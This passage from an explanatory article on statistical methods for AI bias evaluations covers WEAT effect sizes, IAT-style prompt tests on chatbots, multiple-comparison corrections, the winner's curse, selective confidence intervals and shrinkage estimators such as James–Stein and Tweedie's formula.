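Some effect sizes in the AI bias literature are called d but are not Cohen's d. The best known comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In an embedding trained on web text, they found many of the associations that IAT studies have found in people, from harmless ones about flowers and insects to stereotypes about race and gender.

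Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, uses two lists of target words, such as male and female names, and two lists of attributes, such as career and family words. Each target word gets a score: its average similarity to the first attribute list minus its average similarity to the second. The effect size is then

(average score of first target list − average score of second) / standard deviation of all the scores.

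Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by the spread within the groups, while WEAT divides it by the spread of both groups combined. That spread includes the difference between the means, which limits the effect size. If the groups are the same size and their means are Δ apart, each mean is Δ/2 from the overall mean, so the overall variance is the variance within the groups plus Δ²/4. The standard deviation is therefore at least Δ/2, and the effect size cannot exceed 2.

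If d is the difference divided by the spread within the lists, the WEAT figure is d/√(1 + d²/4). The two are close for small effects but not for large ones. A d of 0.5 gives a WEAT figure of 0.49, a d of 2 gives 1.41, and a d of 8 gives 1.94. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, give an example in which the target words "he" and "man" score 0.5 and 0.3, while "woman" and "she" score −0.6 and −0.3. The WEAT effect size is about 1.9. Cohen's d for the same scores is 4.7, which Hedges' correction would cut to 2.7 because there are only two degrees of freedom. Readers cannot safely compare a WEAT figure with effect sizes from psychology experiments until they know which formula produced it.

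A large WEAT effect size doesn't have to mean a strong association either. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) show in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that the effect size reaches its maximum when all the words in one list have the same score and all the words in the other have the exact opposite score. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 give an effect size of 2, as do scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Reducing the variation within the lists raises the effect size even if the groups are no easier to tell apart. The effect size can also be zero when individual words have strong associations that cancel out. An evaluator who uses it to check whether a debiasing method worked could be misled in either direction.

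Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to averaging similarities before dividing by the standard deviation. Each word's score is already an average over many attributes, and averages vary less than the individual values. Suppose individual similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08 and nothing else distinguishes the words within a list. With eight words in each attribute list, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, so a difference of 0.02 between the target lists is a Cohen's d of 0.5. With 32 words in each, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and the same difference is a d of 1.0. Cohen's d doubles because the association is measured more precisely, even though it is no stronger. Averaging many responses to each prompt before calculating d can have the same effect.

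To see what chance alone could produce, they simulated an embedding without any bias, with eight words in every list. They examined one unusually striking result, which had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. Yet the gap between the two groups of words was small in the individual distances. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute list and from −0.03 to 0.009 for the other.

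If the word scores are independent, a single test on an unbiased embedding gives an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction a little less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who ran forty such tests would have a better than one-in-four chance of finding at least one effect that large, and the largest positive effect size would average about 1.1. Large effect sizes can arise without bias because the short word lists make each test noisy and the evaluator picks the largest result.

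Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed published word lists using the individual distances and added neutral words for comparison. They usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias. Their uncertainty intervals were wide, and most of the differences were small. This does not show that embeddings are unbiased, because a moderate bias would also be hard to detect with short lists.

### Association tests on chatbots

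Companies often keep their models' embeddings private, so researchers have adapted the IAT to prompts. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels next to each. For example, models wrote "Julia" or "Ben" beside words about weddings and offices. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice follows the stereotype and 0 means there is no association. A second test asked models to make decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management.

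The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word test used 33,600 different prompts, about 200 for each combination of model and stereotype. The researchers varied the wording, shuffled the word order and used a language model to generate some of the word lists. This is much better than repeating one prompt 200 times, but prompts about the same stereotype still share much of their content, so they are not fully independent.

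Bai and colleagues found bias in both tests on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. They report a t statistic, the average divided by its standard error, of 76.39 for the word test as a whole and 36.25 for the decisions. A t statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so these high values partly reflect the large number of responses. Dividing each by the square root of its number of responses gives a d of about 0.42 for word associations, which is a little below medium, and 0.22 for decisions, which is small. With 200 prompts instead of 33,600, the same word associations would give a t of about 6.

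Bai and colleagues compare t values across four categories and conclude that race shows the greatest bias, followed by gender, health and religion. But their tests include nine stereotypes about race and only three about religion. If every stereotype had the same number of prompts, race would have three times as many as religion, and its t value would be 1.7 times as large even if the standardised effects were equal. The t values are therefore poor evidence that race is the worst category, though it may well be, since some of its stereotypes also have among the highest raw scores.

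The general finding does not depend on picking the largest result, because bias appears on nearly every stereotype tested. Sampling error is also fairly small for each combination of model and stereotype. A score between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 1, so with 200 independent prompts the standard error is at most about 0.07. The winner's curse could still reorder combinations with similar scores, but could not by itself produce a score near 1.

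Another result in the paper shows how much averaging can change a standardised measure. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word-test scores with an embedding-based score for the same material, using OpenAI's public embedding models as a stand-in for GPT-4's own. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The higher figure describes agreement between averages for whole stereotypes, so quoting it alone would make the two tests seem more interchangeable than they are for any one prompt.

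For very consistent models, the raw score is also easier to interpret than d. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". If a model did this on every prompt, the standard deviation would be zero and d would have no finite value, but the raw score would be 1.

The same problem can affect comparisons between settings of one model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* finds that, in some cases, models show less bias on IAT-style tasks when they reason before answering. Suppose reasoning lowers a model's average score from 0.4 to 0.3 but also makes its answers more varied, raising the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6. Its d would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. An evaluator who reported only d would conclude that reasoning had halved the bias, when the average score had fallen by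 only a quarter.

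## Corrections for multiple comparisons, and what they leave uncorrected

Suppose a model has no bias on any of forty axes, and an evaluator tests each axis at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no bias. If the tests are independent, the chance that all forty find none is 0.95^40, or 13%. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore 87%. On average, the evaluator will get two false positives.

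Corrections for multiple comparisons effectively lower the false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence from each test. However, they only determine which effects an evaluator can declare significant. They do not change the estimated sizes of those effects, so the headline effect remains overstated.

### Three procedures on one list

The best-known corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect is zero. The table shows the seven smallest p-values from an invented run of the forty-axis suite, in which each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The other 33 p-values are above 0.05. The table lists the measured effects as absolute values.

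| Rank | Measured effect (points) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.0013 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.0054 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.0060 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 0.0210 | 0.00125 | 0.00143 | 0.00750 |
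| 7 | 4.2 | 0.0360 | 0.00125 | 0.00147 | 0.00875 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so an axis passes only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and two axes do. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of at least one false positive across the forty tests is at most 40 × 0.125%, or 5%. This holds even if the errors on different axes are correlated.

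Holm's procedure takes the p-values in order from the smallest, compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Here three axes pass. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. To see why, suppose that thirty of the forty axes have no true effect. When the procedure reaches the first of those thirty, at most ten other axes have already passed, so the limit is at most 0.05/30. The chance that any of the thirty p-values falls below 0.05/30 is at most 5%. Since Holm's limits are never stricter than Bonferroni's, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for testing.

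The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The limit for rank k is k × 0.05/40. The evaluator finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then declares that axis and every axis with a smaller p-value significant. In this list the fourth p-value exceeds its limit, but the fifth is within its limit, so all five pass. If none of the forty axes had a true effect, about 40 × 0.0060 = 0.24 of them would have p-values of 0.0060 or less. Five do, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.24/5, or just under 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that this rate equals the family-wise error rate when no true effects exist and is smaller otherwise, which is why their procedure can declare more results significant.

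### The effects that pass are still too large

The measured effect on the top axis is 7.4 points, and none of the three corrections changes it. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the forty-axis example, the true effect on an axis with that estimate averages 3.7 points.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, show the same pattern with data from a real trial of a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Without correction, the effect is significant at seven sites. Benjamini–Hochberg reduces this to six and Bonferroni to five, but neither changes the estimated effect at any site.

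Van Zwet and Cator proved that a stricter threshold increases the exaggeration factor for any given true effect. With forty tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.23 standard errors from zero, or 6.5 points, compared with 3.9 points without the correction. The next table applies the earlier threshold formula to both.

| True effect (points) | Chance of passing at 5% | Exaggeration factor at 5% | Chance of passing Bonferroni | Exaggeration factor after Bonferroni |
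|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.8 | 0.3% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.5 | 1.3% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.4 | 11% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 1.01 | 78% | 1.1 |

A true effect of 2 points, equal to one standard error, almost never passes the Bonferroni threshold, but when it does, the evaluator reports it as about 7 points.

The problem is less severe across the whole suite, because a stricter threshold also favours axes with larger true effects. With Bonferroni, an average of 0.9 axes pass, compared with six or seven at the 5% level. The axes that pass Bonferroni have an average estimate of 7.4 points and an average true effect of 3.7. The exaggeration factor is still 2, but the overstatement grows from 2.6 points to 3.7.

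Bonferroni correction makes the estimated direction of a bias more reliable. The share of passing axes whose estimate has the wrong sign falls from about 4% to about 0.6%. However, no axis passes in about 40% of suites, even though every axis in this example has some true effect. A reader who sees "significant after Bonferroni correction" can be more confident that the model favours the group named, but not in the estimated size of the bias.

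### Intervals around the largest estimate

A confidence interval estimates the size of an effect, but the ordinary 95% interval around the largest of many estimates can contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If all forty true effects are equal, it contains the true effect only when the largest of the forty errors is below 1.96 standard errors. Each error has a 97.5% chance of being below that limit, so the probability that the interval contains the true effect is 0.975^40, or 36%. That probability is 78% with ten axes and still 95% with two. When the true effects vary as in the forty-axis example, it is about 73%, as calculated earlier.

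The simplest correction is to use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all forty contain their true values in at least 95% of suites. The interval for the headline axis therefore has at least 95% coverage too, whichever axis is selected. The Bonferroni version extends 3.23 standard errors each way, which makes it 65% wider than the ordinary interval. For a headline effect of 6.1 points, the interval grows from 2.2–10.0 to between −0.4 and 12.6. It is still centred on 6.1, so half of it lies above an estimate that is probably too high.

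Many evaluators who report only a few intervals don't need all forty to be right. In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true effect. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that simultaneous intervals always control this rate, but that controlling it does not guarantee simultaneous coverage.

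With Benjamini and Yekutieli's method, if an evaluator selects R of the forty axes, each reported interval has an error rate of R × 0.05/40. For the five axes that passed Benjamini–Hochberg, that is 0.625%, and the intervals extend 5.5 points each way instead of the 6.5 that Bonferroni gives. The top axis gets an interval from about 2 to 13. *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals* (Zhao, 2022) shows that the method's intervals are wider than necessary. For a single headline effect, R = 1 and the method gives the Bonferroni interval.

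### Conditional and hybrid intervals

Another approach uses the fact that the headline estimate had to exceed the second-largest. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops this approach for policies chosen because they did best in a trial. Suppose the headline estimate is 6.1 points and the second-largest is 5.0. Given the other estimates, the top axis could have come first only with an estimate above 5.0, so its possible estimates follow a bell curve with everything below 5.0 cut off. For each possible true effect, the evaluator calculates where 6.1 falls on that cut-off curve. The conditional interval contains every true effect for which 6.1 falls in the middle 95% of the curve.

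The same calculation gives a corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. With a runner-up at 5.0, it is 4.2 points.

The winner's confidence interval can become very wide when the top two estimates are close. If the runner-up is at 6.0, the winner had to exceed 6.0, so an estimate of 6.1 is unsurprising even if the true effect is far below zero. The data therefore rule out almost no low values. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that such intervals can be infinitely long.

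Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method limits how wide a conditional interval can get. It starts with a very wide simultaneous interval, such as one with 99.5% coverage, and then computes the conditional interval assuming the true value lies inside the first one. The final interval therefore can't extend beyond the first. The 5% error allowance includes the small chance that the assumption is wrong.

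This table compares the methods for a headline estimate of 6.1 points, with independent errors and the hybrid method starting from a 99.5% interval.

| Runner-up (points) | Ordinary | Simultaneous | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.2 to 10.0 | −0.4 to 12.6 | 1.4 to 10.0 | 1.3 to 10.1 |
| 5.0 | 2.2 to 10.0 | −0.4 to 12.6 | −7.6 to 9.8 | −1.5 to 9.9 |
| 6.0 | 2.2 to 10.0 | −0.4 to 12.6 | −141 to 7.1 | −1.6 to 7.3 |

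The second row is typical of the forty-axis suite, where the runner-up averages about 5 points. In the third row, the lower end of the conditional interval is impossible, because a gap between two percentages can't exceed 100 points. The hybrid interval avoids this, and its upper end, unlike that of the simultaneous interval, is lower when the runner-up is close to the largest gap.

The intervals differ similarly in real data. In a charity experiment with 37 versions of a fundraising letter, the best version raised $1.52 per recipient, with an ordinary interval of $0.83 to $2.20. In an earlier draft of their paper, Andrews and colleagues calculate a simultaneous interval of $0.40 to $2.63, a conditional one of −$47.66 to $1.42 and a hybrid one of $0.19 to $1.47. The hybrid interval excludes the original estimate. In another application, which covers 50 American commuting zones, they select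 neighbourhoods where children from poor families go on to earn more. Ordinary intervals for the advantage of the selected neighbourhoods are on average 1.13 percentile points wide, hybrid ones 3.58 and conditional ones 21.46.

Conditional intervals are wider, but they give a stronger guarantee. A simultaneous or hybrid interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time on average over all the axes that might have come first. Its coverage can be much lower in the rare cases when an axis with a small true effect comes first, since only a huge error could have put it there. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that a claim about a particular winner, such as drug A in a clinical trial, needs a guarantee that holds given that it won. By that argument, "the model's gender bias is between 2 and 10 points" needs a conditional interval if the evaluator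 chose gender because it came first. Andrews and colleagues nonetheless recommend the hybrid method as the default. This seems right for bias suites, because a conditional interval can be so wide that it includes impossible values, which does not help anyone decide what to do about a model.

Conditional and hybrid intervals require an estimate of how the errors on different axes are correlated, which an evaluator may not have. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a method that works without this estimate. Its "zoom correction" assigns little of the 5% error allowance to axes whose measured bias is far below the largest, so its simplest version amounts to a Bonferroni correction over only the axes with measured bias close to the largest. When the largest measured bias is far above the rest, the interval shrinks towards the ordinary one.

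Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. With 2024 data from the site and a 10% error rate, a full Bonferroni correction left nine models that might have had the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction left six.

In the forty-axis suite, though, the zoom correction usually doesn't improve on Bonferroni. Its simplest version gives exactly the Bonferroni interval whenever the Bonferroni intervals of the top and bottom candidates overlap. Here they overlap if the two estimates are less than 12.9 points apart, and the typical gap is about 12. If the headline effect were 30 points, the zoom interval would extend about 4.0 points each way, almost the same as the ordinary interval's 3.9.

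In simulations, Zrnic and Fithian find that the hybrid method is usually the most precise when the errors follow bell curves with known correlations, though their own method is often nearly as precise. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) describes a more general method that also covers evaluators who report every result above a threshold. For a single winner, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) finds that this general method's intervals are wider on average than the hybrid method's in every setting tested.

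These methods can also show when the winner's curse alone doesn't explain a disappointing follow-up. In an American trial of job training for school dropouts, one of 13 sites raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government copied that site's programme at 12 new sites, earnings fell by $1,135. Andrews and colleagues simulated the original trial and found that ordinary estimates for the winning site were too high about 85% of the time. But on the actual data, the conditional and hybrid results were close to the ordinary ones, because the winning site was clearly ahead of the others. They conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure, and that the programme's true effect must have differed between the two studies.

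### The case against routine correction

Gelman and colleagues think researchers usually shouldn't apply these corrections at all. They argue mainly that a family-wise error rate concerns mistakes about effects of exactly zero, and in most fields hardly any effect is exactly zero. They would rather limit wrong signs and exaggerated sizes. In one of their examples, an American education agency compared average maths scores between states and corrected for the number of comparisons. Nobody believed that any two states had identical averages, so the correction guarded against an error that could not occur. The same is true of the forty-axis example.

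They also object that corrections widen the intervals but leave the estimates unchanged. They prefer hierarchical models, which use the results from all the axes to pull each estimate towards the average.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) also objects that it is a fallacy to judge an individual hypothesis by an error rate for a whole family of tests. An evaluator who set out to test only gender has a 5% chance of a false positive on gender, whatever colleagues do with religion and age. This argument is good when the evaluator chose gender in advance, but it fails for a headline effect, because the evaluator would have reported religion or age instead if either had shown the largest bias.

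Gelman and colleagues simulated a study of exam coaching in eight schools where the true effects differed little. Without correction, an average of 7% of the 28 comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. They write that corrections are "clearly necessary here" for anyone who relies on ordinary tests. With their hierarchical model, only 0.5% of comparisons were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. They therefore agree that the problem is real, but prefer to address it with a hierarchical model rather than a correction.

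The main objection to their remedy is that it depends on a model of how the true effects vary. In the neighbourhood study, Andrews and colleagues tested a common version that assumes the true effects follow a bell curve. It reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone, and coverage was lower on average where the bell curve fit poorly. Simultaneous and hybrid intervals need no assumption about how the true effects vary.

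Gelman and colleagues are right that a correction does not fix the overstatement if it leaves the estimate at 6.1 points, and this is the point that matters most for bias evaluations. But a suite may include many axes on which a model has almost no bias, such as the applicant's birth month. These near-zero effects produce significant results about as often as exact zeros do, and a correction keeps most of those results out of the report.

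### Counting tests that nobody recorded

Every correction depends on the number of tests, and the number in a published report may be too low. Suppose an evaluator tries five wordings of the prompts on each of forty axes and reports only the wording with the largest effect for each axis. For an unbiased model with independent errors, the headline figure is the largest of 200 errors and averages 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 for one wording per axis. If the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction for forty tests, the family-wise error rate is 22% instead of the intended 5%.

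*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists many such choices in AI evaluation. Researchers can pick the prompt, the scoring metric, the subset of questions or the testing software after seeing the results, often without correcting for the number of options they tried. Subtle differences in prompt formatting made one model score about 30% lower on a standard knowledge test with one piece of testing software than with others. The paper mostly describes developers who want high scores, and it doesn't estimate how common the practices are. An evaluator looking for a striking bias has the same choices and may have a similar incentive.

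It is not obvious which tests to count. Gelman and colleagues accept a Bonferroni correction for the claim about attractive parents and daughters discussed earlier, because true differences in sex ratio are close to zero. The published analysis compared the most attractive parents with everyone else. They count five natural ways to make the comparison and four ways to use the survey's three rounds, which gives 20 possible tests. The p-value of 0.015 is well above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. Their count includes analyses that the researcher may never have run but could have chosen if the data had looked different.

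A sensible rule is to count every analysis that the evaluator would have reported if it had given the strongest result. Nobody can apply this rule exactly, but a rough upper limit on the count is often enough because the significance threshold rises slowly as the count grows. With a standard error of 2 points, the Bonferroni threshold is 6.5 points for 40 tests, 7.3 for 200 and 8.7 for 4,000. A measured effect of 12 points passes on any plausible count, but whether an effect of 7 points passes depends on how many analyses the evaluator tried and did not write down.

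Bonferroni is also too strict when the analyses overlap, as when two metrics score the same responses. An evaluator who kept a full log can avoid this by simulation. For each pair of CVs, a computer swaps the labels "woman" and "man" at random, which removes any real gender effect, and does the same for the other axes. It then repeats the search with every wording, metric and subgroup, and records the largest effect. Doing this a thousand times shows how large the biggest effect tends to be by chance alone. The method works only if the log includes the analyses that found nothing.

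Leech and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their analysis plan before they start, and note that this is easier for evaluations than for the messier work of designing models. An evaluator who has already searched freely can still publish a plan before measuring the bias again with new prompts. If the evaluator fixes the axis, wording and metric before writing those prompts, the second study is a single test with an ordinary 95% interval, however many analyses came before it.

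## Shrinkage estimators: correcting the size of the top result

Corrections for multiple comparisons leave the largest measured effect at 6.1 points, although the true effect behind it averages 3.1. Shrinkage instead moves the estimate for each axis towards a common value, usually the average of the whole suite, and moves it further when the measurements are noisier.

The earlier calculation that halved 6.1 to 3.1 required knowing how much the true effects vary. An evaluator doesn't know this but can work it out from the forty estimates, whose variance is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the errors. In this suite, the estimates have a variance of about 8 (in squared percentage points), and the error variance, calculated from the number of prompts, is 4. The variance of the true effects is therefore about 4. This is half of the total, so the evaluator halves the distance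 between each estimate and the average. The average is close to zero, so 6.1 becomes about 3.1 and −4 becomes about −2.

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. A Bayesian calculation combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes how large true effects tend to be, and empirical Bayes estimates that prior from the same data.

Senn (2008) explains why it makes sense to shrink estimates that have no statistical bias. Having no statistical bias means that the estimates for a given true effect average out to that effect. But an evaluator starts with an estimate and wants to know the average true effect behind estimates of that size. Senn compares confusing the two to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European.

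Forty axes give only a rough estimate of the variance of the true effects. The observed variance typically differs from its long-run value of 8 by about 1.8. The evaluator would keep 35% of each estimate if the observed variance were 6.2 and 59% if it were 9.8, so a headline estimate of 6.1 could shrink to anything between 2.2 and 3.6. With ten axes, the range would be 0.3 to 4.0. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron writes that empirical Bayes methods need large numbers of parallel problems to be effective, and most bias suites are small by that standard.

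Correlated errors can make an evaluator shrink the top result too much. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, only half of the error variance spreads the estimates apart, so the observed variance is about 6. An evaluator who subtracts the full error variance of 4 would conclude that one third of the variation is real, when the correct share is two thirds. The headline result averages 5.3 points and the true effect 3.5, but the evaluator would report 1.8. The correct amount to subtract is the part of the error variance that the axes do not share.

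### The James–Stein estimator

The case for shrinkage doesn't depend on the true effects following a bell curve. Gu, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short argument. Suppose the evaluator moves every estimate a fraction b of the way towards zero. This reduces the variance of the sampling error from σ² to (1 − b)²σ², but it also makes an axis with a true effect of θ too small by bθ on average. If A is the average of θ² over the axes, the average squared error is

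(1 − b)²σ² + b²A.

The expected squared error is smallest when b = σ²/(σ² + A). The evaluator doesn't know A, but the squares of the estimates average σ² + A, so the evaluator can use them to estimate the right amount of shrinkage for the suite as a whole.

The James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, puts this into practice. In the version that shrinks towards the mean of the k estimates, an estimate x becomes

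mean + [1 − (k − 3)σ²/S] × (x − mean),

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their mean. One might expect k − 1 in place of k − 3, since that is the usual divisor for a variance. But 1/S is too large on average, for the same reason that dividing by an estimated standard deviation makes Cohen's d too large, and k − 3 offsets this exactly when the true effects follow a bell curve. With forty axes, an error variance of 4 and S = 296, the term in square brackets is one half.

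James and Stein proved that if the errors follow bell curves with equal variance, the shrunken estimates have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true effects are. This requires at least three axes when shrinking towards zero, and at least four for the version above. In the forty-axis suite, the average squared error falls from 4 to about 2.2.

The estimator also works when the model has no bias. The estimates then vary about as much as error alone would make them, so the term in brackets is close to zero. In more than 40% of such suites the term is negative, and evaluators normally replace it with zero, which gives every axis the same estimate. The raw headline averages 4.3 points, but shrinkage usually brings it below 1.

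### Unequal errors can change the ranking

When every axis has the same standard error, shrinkage moves the estimates closer together but leaves their order alone. Real suites often measure some axes more precisely than others. If axis i has standard error σᵢ, and m is the average true effect, the normal empirical Bayes estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²) × (xᵢ − m).

The evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the observed variance. Shrinkage then keeps a share of each axis's estimate that depends on the estimate's precision. Suppose m is zero and τ is 2 points, as before, and consider two axes.

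| Axis | Raw estimate | Standard error | Share kept | Shrunken estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 8.0 | 4 | 20% | 1.6 | −1.9 to 5.1 |
| Gender | 4.0 | 1 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The raw effect for nationality is twice that for gender, but the shrunken effect is half that for gender. The evaluator has learned little about nationality, so the low estimate does not show that the model treats nationalities fairly, and the upper ends of the two intervals are almost the same. A report that gave only the shrunken estimates would hide this uncertainty.

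In the earlier suite with twenty precise axes and twenty noisy ones, the largest raw estimate nearly always came from the noisy half, and the true effect on that axis averaged 1.8 points. After shrinkage, the top axis came from the precise half about 95% of the time, and its true effect averaged 3.4 points. Shrinkage therefore corrects the size of the top estimate and also helps the evaluator find an axis with a larger true bias.

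### Tweedie's formula

The estimators so far shrink all estimates with the same standard error by the same proportion, however large the estimates are. This is right if the true effects follow a bell curve, but not if most axes have almost no bias and a few have a great deal. Tweedie's formula works for any distribution of true effects. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents it as a way to correct the largest few of many estimates, which are likely to be too large.

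Let p(z) be the density of the estimates, so that p is high where many axes have an estimate near z. A bell curve centred on a true effect μ has a slope at z equal to its height there times (μ − z)/σ². Averaging this over all the true effects that could have produced z gives the slope of p. Rearranging the result gives

expected true effect = z + σ² × (slope of log p at z).

Above zero, larger estimates are usually rarer than smaller ones, so the slope of log p is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. In the forty-axis suite, log p falls by 0.76 per point at z = 6.1. Multiplying this by the error variance of 4 gives a correction of 3.05 points, which lowers the estimate to 3.05, as before. In the earlier example where 10% of axes have a true effect of 6.3 points and the rest have none, the slope at 6.1 is only −0.18, so the estimate falls to 5.4.

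*Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) observes that a quadratic curve for log p gives shrinkage towards a common value, as in James–Stein. It also notes that Herbert Robbins credited Tweedie's formula to a 1947 paper by Tweedie, but that Dyson had used the same correction in 1926.

The evaluator needs only p, which describes the estimates, and doesn't have to specify how the true effects vary. Forde and colleagues describe how geneticists estimate p by dividing the range of the estimates into intervals of equal width and fitting a smooth curve to the number of estimates in each. Zöllner and Pritchard's correction for threshold selection, by contrast, uses only the selected result.

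A genome study may have hundreds of thousands of estimates, but a bias suite may have forty, of which only one or two exceed 5 points, so the slope at the top is close to guesswork. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that the resulting error equals the error in the slope multiplied by σ². In the forty-axis suite, getting the slope wrong by 0.25 changes the headline figure by 1 point. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) adds that Efron's method assumes independent estimates, and estimates from a suite that reuses its CVs aren't independent. For most bias suites, assuming a bell curve or another simple shape, and stating that assumption openly, is probably safer than estimating the shape from the data.

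### Dawid's paradox

None of these formulas treats an axis differently because it ranked first. The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. A Bayesian's conclusion about a quantity already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the Bayesian chose the quantity in advance or picked it because its result was the most extreme. To someone trained to correct for selection, this looks like ignoring the problem.

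Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested the claim by simulation, using drugs in place of axes. He drew true effects from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and added errors with a variance of 4, so each estimate should be shrunk to a fifth of its size. In 500 runs he picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the largest estimate. When he fitted a line predicting true effects from estimates, the slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had larger estimates and larger true effects, but a winner was no worse than a randomly chosen drug with the same estimate.

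Dawid's claim is therefore correct if the prior is correct. In the forty-axis suite, an evaluator who assumes that τ is 10 points, perhaps to avoid prejudging the result, would keep 96% of each estimate and report 5.9 points. This is a proper Bayesian analysis, but it leaves nearly all of the winner's curse uncorrected. An evaluator who assumes that τ is 1 point would report 1.2 points, which is far too low.

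Senn explains why the other drugs' results make no difference in Dawid's example. Using a specific bell curve as the prior amounts to claiming full knowledge of the population the drugs come from, so results from nine more drugs cannot add to that knowledge. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (Senn, 2012), he says that a prior can be vague about a single drug's effect and yet "infinitely informative" about the population.

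His remedy is a hierarchical prior. Each class of similar drugs has an unknown average effect, and the individual drugs vary around it. The other results then matter because they help to estimate that average. In his example, one drug has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1. The error variance is 0.5, and the total prior variance for a single drug is fixed at 1. The table shows how the estimate for the first drug changes with the share of this prior variance that lies between drugs of the same class.

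| Share of variance within the class | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

If the evaluator had tested only the first drug, the answer would be 2.0 in every row. With other drugs, the answer depends on a choice that a prior for one drug doesn't require. Senn finds this disturbing because people may struggle to say what their prior experience implies about that choice. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), he says the hierarchical version partly restores the intuition that selection matters, but he declines to side with either school of statistics. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, still asks whether a Bayesian adjustment is needed, and lists a 2012 paper by Yekutieli that develops one.

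In practice, the model for a bias suite must include everything the evaluator selected from. If a research group measures forty axes and publishes only the seven largest results, a reader cannot recover the spread of the true effects by applying the usual formula to those seven, although the group could have done so with all forty.

### When the outlier is real

James and Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across all the axes, so estimates for some axes can get worse while the total improves. Axes with the largest true effects are most at risk of this. This is a serious objection to shrinkage in safety work, where the evaluator may be looking for one severe failure among many harmless results.

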